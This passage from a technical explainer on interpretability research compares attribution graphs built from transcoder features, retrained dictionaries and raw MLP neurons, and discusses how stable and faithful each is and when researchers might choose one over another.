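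This settles part of the question about addition. A description that breaks a curve into features can still be true. Gurnee and colleagues think a graph of features may be a true account of the computation but can be needlessly complicated, a problem they call a complexity tax. Their result is only indirect evidence about transcoders, because their features came from a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary trained on several layers at once. Nobody has yet shown that Claude's lookup features for addition mark out a helix in the same way.

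The study also shows how much a single graph leaves unexplained. At first, the researchers worked without features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Features helped them see where to look, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The features' roles became clear only after the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

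### Twelve prompts and no shared feature

Graphs of different prompts are hard to compare because the same mechanism may involve different features in each one. The twelve "during" prompts, for example, had no active feature in common. Ameisen and colleagues also found that features tended to become less general as the CLT grew.

A larger dictionary can have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for US cities may be inactive on New York and Los Angeles because narrower features cover them.

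Counting shared features can therefore make two runs look more different than they are. If a dictionary has six features that promote "during" and each prompt activates two of them at random, two prompts will have none of these features in common 40% of the time, even if the model does the same thing on both. Counting can also make runs look more similar than they are, because features that respond to any English sentence appear in both graphs even if the mechanisms differ.

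Smaller dictionaries reduce feature splitting but capture less of the computation. Grouping features into supernodes hides the splitting without solving it, because a researcher who uses one label on several diagrams is only hypothesizing that different features do the same job.

### Grouping features automatically

Birardi and Paulo's automatic grouping method makes such labels less subjective. A language model writes four or five related prompts, called probes. Fixed rules then use each feature's activity on the probes to assign it a role, such as detecting a word or promoting one as the output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

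One feature in the graph for the Dallas prompt shows why probe prompts help. On the original prompt it was most active on "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the probes it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the method labelled it as promoting "capital".

Besides the swaps to Texas described earlier, Birardi and Paulo tried swaps between every pair of states and tested three other kinds of question in the same way. For the comparison, they used the same number of random features from the same layers.

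| Question | Swaps tested | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The groups clearly carry information about the items, at least in the first two rows. But the researchers counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a better strength when the standard one failed. They ran the same search for random features but made only three attempts. The percentages therefore measure how often at least one version of the swap can succeed, and a combination fixed in advance would succeed less often.

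On three of the four questions, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the grouped features did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. A test on other prompts should therefore require a specific new answer, not only the loss of the old one.

This method is good for finding candidate groups for a family of similar prompts. It doesn't show that the arrows between the groups are the same from prompt to prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues still listed merging graphs as an open problem in 2025. Birardi and Paulo tested one model, one dictionary and one type of factual question, and didn't measure how sensitive the groups are to the rules' thresholds.

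### Training the same dictionary twice

Changing the dictionary while keeping the model fixed shows how much of a graph depends on the dictionary. No public release offered a second training run, so Li trained sparse autoencoders on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M several times, with different random starting weights. Any difference between the graphs therefore came from the autoencoders.

Li tried to reconstruct the graph of one run, A, from the graph of another, B. The simplest method pairs each feature in A with at most one in B. The alternative writes each of A's features as a combination of a few of B's. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the matrices of edge weights, then

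$$W_A \approx N\, W_B\, M,$$

where the sparse matrices $M$ and $N$ contain the combinations for the features at the start and end of each edge. The score is the share of the graph's squared size that the reconstruction recovers:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum \|W_A - \hat{W}_A\|_F^2}{\sum \|W_A\|_F^2}.$$

Only a fifth of A's decoder vectors matched a single vector in B. One-to-one matching recovered 0.22 of the graph, while sparse combinations recovered 0.57. Much of the apparent disagreement between two dictionaries is therefore the same information divided differently, though even the combinations failed to recover 0.43 of the graph.

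An attribution graph contains only active features, which makes the match between A and B worse. Li next tried to reconstruct only the edges between A's active features, an easier target than the whole graph. The score was 0.85 with all of B's features available, but fell to 0.47 with only B's active features. The drop was nearly as large, at 0.34, when A and B had the same starting weights but a different order of training data.

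For example, suppose one of A's features is an equal mix of two perpendicular features in B. Either one alone can account for at most half of the squared length of A's feature. If one of them is inactive on the prompt, half of A's feature has no counterpart in B's graph, although B's dictionary represents all of it.

Most of the missing features were close to being active. Restoring the 10% of B's inactive features with the smallest margins recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. So if a node in one graph seems to be missing from another, it is worth checking the features just below the threshold before concluding that the second dictionary lacks it. Li's figures come from TopK autoencoders in a very small model, and transcoders may transfer better or worse.

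Some features are more stable than these results suggest. In the study of line breaks, dictionaries of different sizes learned character-count features that covered very similar ranges, though some features did split. Of three features active from about 20 to 45 characters, one responded at any line width, another responded more strongly on long lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of a line.

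### A known circuit with different parts

Another check is to build a graph for a task that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found that, for this task, certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

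Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated which end years each of the graph's main features promoted.

The graph did contain features for larger numbers, but they divided the task differently from the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60 and depended little on the starting year. It promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features were extremely narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 1711. Goodfire also found features with no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted multiples of 5. Another promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones, and was also active before the second half of phrases like "pros and cons".

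Both accounts may still be correct, since a set of narrow features could together compute the same comparison as a few broad neurons. Goodfire selected its features on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues pooled many prompts, and Goodfire suggests that pooling might remove some of the distractions. The calculation also treats each feature in isolation, and its results often disagreed with the text examples on which the feature was most active. Because the two studies used different units and chose them differently, comparing them can't show which change caused the difference in results.

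### What to repeat, and how to read the results

A claim about one output needs only its own prompt and tests on the original model. For a claim about a task, the following order keeps the causes of disagreement separate:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and vary the prompts. Some should change the content and keep the wording, and others should do the reverse. Include a few where the mechanism should not operate.
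2. Keep the prompts fixed and use a dictionary of another size. Gemma 2 2B already has two public CLTs, so this requires no training.
3. Train a second dictionary with a different seed, if the conclusion depends on individual features and not only on groups.

At each step, the researcher should compare groups of features by their roles and by the effects of changing them, because individual features often won't match. The researcher should decide on the groups and the expected result before running the tests.

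The number of prompts to test depends on how general the claim is. A mechanism that fails on 5% of prompts would pass 20 randomly chosen tests in a row 36% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 passes in a row, and the result applies only to the kind of prompt sampled.

| Result | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| Features differ, but groups and intervention effects agree | The claim about the groups stands, but individual features are not established as the model's units |
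| The intervention works on some prompts and fails on others | The claim covers only the prompts where it works, and the model may use another mechanism elsewhere |
| A node is missing with another seed or size | Check combinations of features and those just below the threshold before treating it as absent |
| Two dictionaries give different intermediate steps | Neither graph settles the matter, so test the disputed step in the original model |

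Agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them are trained for sparsity and may split the same curve in activation space into similar features. If several features cover neighbouring ranges of one quantity, such as a number or a position, it is worth plotting the model's average activations at each value. A simple curve would suggest that many of the graph's nodes describe a single variable, and moving the activations along the curve would test whether the model uses that variable.

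## Using neurons or sparser models when learned features fall short

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can give different graphs. One solution is to build the graph from the model's own neurons instead. Researchers had mostly dismissed this approach because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several results from 2026 make it more attractive. Other options are to use a different kind of substitute for the MLP layers or to train a model that is easier to explain.

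### Building a graph from neurons

Each MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. These contributions sum exactly to the layer's output, so a graph of all the neurons needs no error nodes.

In most recent models, the activation of neuron $i$ is a product:

$$a_i = g_i\,\sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are dot products of the layer's input with two of the neuron's vectors, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues draw edges between neurons using a method called RelP, which freezes $\sigma(g_i)$, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. They then halve the gradient through the remaining product, $g_i u_i$, so that the contributions add up correctly.

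Suppose $g$ is 2 and $u$ is 3. Ignoring the frozen factor, the activation is their product, 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for $g$ and 3 × 2 for $u$, a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6.

The resulting edge is still a first-order estimate. If an earlier neuron supplies half of $g$ and half of $u$, its edge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 \times 3 + 1.5 \times 2) = 3.$$

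But removing that neuron leaves $g$ at 1 and $u$ at 1.5, so the activation falls from 6 to 1.5, a drop of 4.5.

A neuron graph removes some errors and keeps others. Its nodes are parts of the original model, not just of a substitute, and no feature can skip a step by writing to later layers. However, attention is still frozen, and the link weights change from prompt to prompt, which loses the main advantage of transcoders. Pruning brings back an unexplained remainder, and people can still mislabel neurons.

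### The thresholded-neuron comparison

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, keeping only the neurons whose activation passed a threshold and varying that threshold. For the same number of active units, transcoders were clearly more accurate at reproducing the MLP outputs and the model's predictions, and easier to interpret.

This showed how well a model performs using its most active neurons, not how good a neuron graph would be. In a graph, a weakly active neuron can rank above a strongly active one if it affects the output more. Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 work never ran its tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder features.

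Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the 2025 result in Gemma 3 4B, where the most active neurons alone reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than a constant guess. Adding the learned linear map described earlier put neurons ahead on predictions, but not on reconstruction. In a readability test of identifying which unit a text had activated, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but worse on texts from the whole activation range. A neuron's label is therefore more reliable when the neuron is strongly active on the prompt.

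Transcoders remained much better at narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The example that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, reaching 20.1%. Such models have many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them per token, so they have far more neurons that can specialise.

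### Circuits for agreement and state capitals

The strongest evidence for neuron circuits comes from the subject–verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 sentence pairs per task, then held all but the top-ranked neurons at their average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, as Marks and colleagues define them, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

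Marks and colleagues had found that circuits built from features were far smaller than circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes. They used the activations inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of its output, which made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten.

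The circuit was less sparse in edges than in nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read. The comparison was also with autoencoders rather than the transcoders used in most attribution graphs. A high score on templated sentences shows that a set of neurons is sufficient, but not that the edges describe the right steps.

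A second experiment comes closer to an attribution graph. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. They picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into the six groups previously identified in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state". Suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with capitals of other states.

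Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

These results make it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of transcoders, since it also appears in a different model with different units. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, so the neat match in the diagram is weaker evidence than the interventions.

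### What readable neurons do and don't establish

Much of the 2026 debate has been about single neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons branching out as they learn. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

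The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't establish how many neurons an explanation needs or whether anyone can trace the links between them.

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, comes closer to studying circuits. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier components drive each one and which later components use its output, then grouped the results into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also tested written descriptions, which let a judge model distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. These results are evidence about the circuit around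 each neuron, but not about a whole path from a prompt to an answer.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

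These counts are consistent with a circuit of 200 neurons. They measure how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text when the others are set to zero. The agreement circuit has to account only for a preference between two verb forms, with the other neurons set to their averages. The counts still suggest that a complete account of a large model would be enormous, even if every neuron were interpretable.

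In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron makes the same contribution in both, although the texts that activate it make it look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

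Those findings concern single neurons. Their work on factual recall is more relevant to circuits. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts. A neuron graph of a fact may therefore have interpretable nodes but many parallel paths, so removing one neuron would be a poor test of the graph.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

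The choice between neurons and transcoders matters less in late layers, because many transcoder features there are nearly copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features generally accounted for about half or more of the activity in late layers. They also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of layers for every transcoder but one.

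Neuron features were also far more stable. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with roughly 9% of the others. The others also stayed closer to their random starting weights. This is a concern because a good test score doesn't show that training found something the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

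An unstable feature isn't necessarily false. Li's experiments showed that combinations of features often match across dictionaries when single features don't, and the results on two-word phrases show that transcoder features can represent concepts that no single neuron does. But an explanation that depends on a feature unlike any neuron needs more testing than one that depends on a neuron-like feature.

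### Sparse mixtures of linear maps

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues proposed a substitute that keeps few active units but makes each one more capable. A sparse mixture of linear transforms predicts the MLP output as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t \gamma_t(\mathbf{x})\, U_t V_t\, \mathbf{x}.$$

The gate $\gamma_t$ is zero for most inputs. When it is nonzero, the matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ map the input to an output. The direction of a transform's output depends on its input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction.

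Using transforms instead of transcoder features could avoid the mistake in Olah's toy model. Near the memorised input, the model passes the first three values through unchanged, and a single transform can do the same. If the first value rises to 1.1 and the gate stays constant, the transform outputs 1.1, 1 and 1, like the model and unlike the transcoder. Ten active features give a Jacobian of rank 10 at most, while ten transforms of rank 8 can reach rank 80.

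Using a mixture of transforms makes the graph more complicated. Each label has to describe a rule instead of a concept, and no single fixed weight connects two transforms because the first one's output direction varies. The mixture is also still a substitute for the original model and has its own reconstruction errors, so its graphs need the same interventions on the original model to check them.

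### Models built to be explained

Someone who can choose the model can build the explanation into it. Steerling-8B, by Madsen and colleagues, has a layer of concepts between the main transformer and the output. Its training text is labeled with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, and every logit is the exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder that the concepts don't cover.

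Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, since the other models also had more training. Scaling experiments with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, are a better guide. In those experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

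Only the last step is exact. The layer could show that a concept for Texas contributed to "Austin", but the transformer below it computes the concepts in the usual opaque way. A graph of the intermediate steps would have all the problems described so far.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, simplified the computation itself by training transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. As with the GPT-2 with sparse attention, the circuits found in these models explain only those models, not the dense models that people already use.

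### Choosing between them

Neurons are also useful without a graph. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

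| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check a suspicious step in a transcoder graph | Neuron graph of the same prompt | Hundreds of nodes to label and group |
| Explain a model that has no transcoder, or one that is still training | Neuron graph | Links hold only for the prompt |
| Study narrow concepts, especially in early layers | Transcoder | Features may not match the model's mechanism |
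| Compare links across many prompts | Per-layer transcoder | Fixed weights describe the substitute |
| Show which concepts contributed to each output of a new product | Model with a concept layer | Earlier steps stay unexplained |

No published comparison yet settles whether neurons or learned features make more faithful graphs. Arora and colleagues tested neurons against autoencoder features on sufficiency, and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested them against transcoders mainly on predictions, reconstruction and replacement scores. A decisive test would build both kinds of graph for the same prompts, with the same limit on the number of nodes. It would then add the same vectors to the original model's residual stream and check which graph better predicts the effects several steps later. Supporters of neither method should choose the vectors, because a graph most easily predicts the effects of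 changing its own nodes.

The most informative prompts would be those where the transcoder graph relies on a feature that matches no neuron. If changing that feature has the predicted distant effects, and a neuron graph of the same size fails to predict them, the learned feature captures something that is hard to see in the neurons. If the neuron graph predicts them equally well, the better choice is the graph that people read more accurately. Researchers could measure this with a blind test in which people use each graph to predict the results of new interventions.
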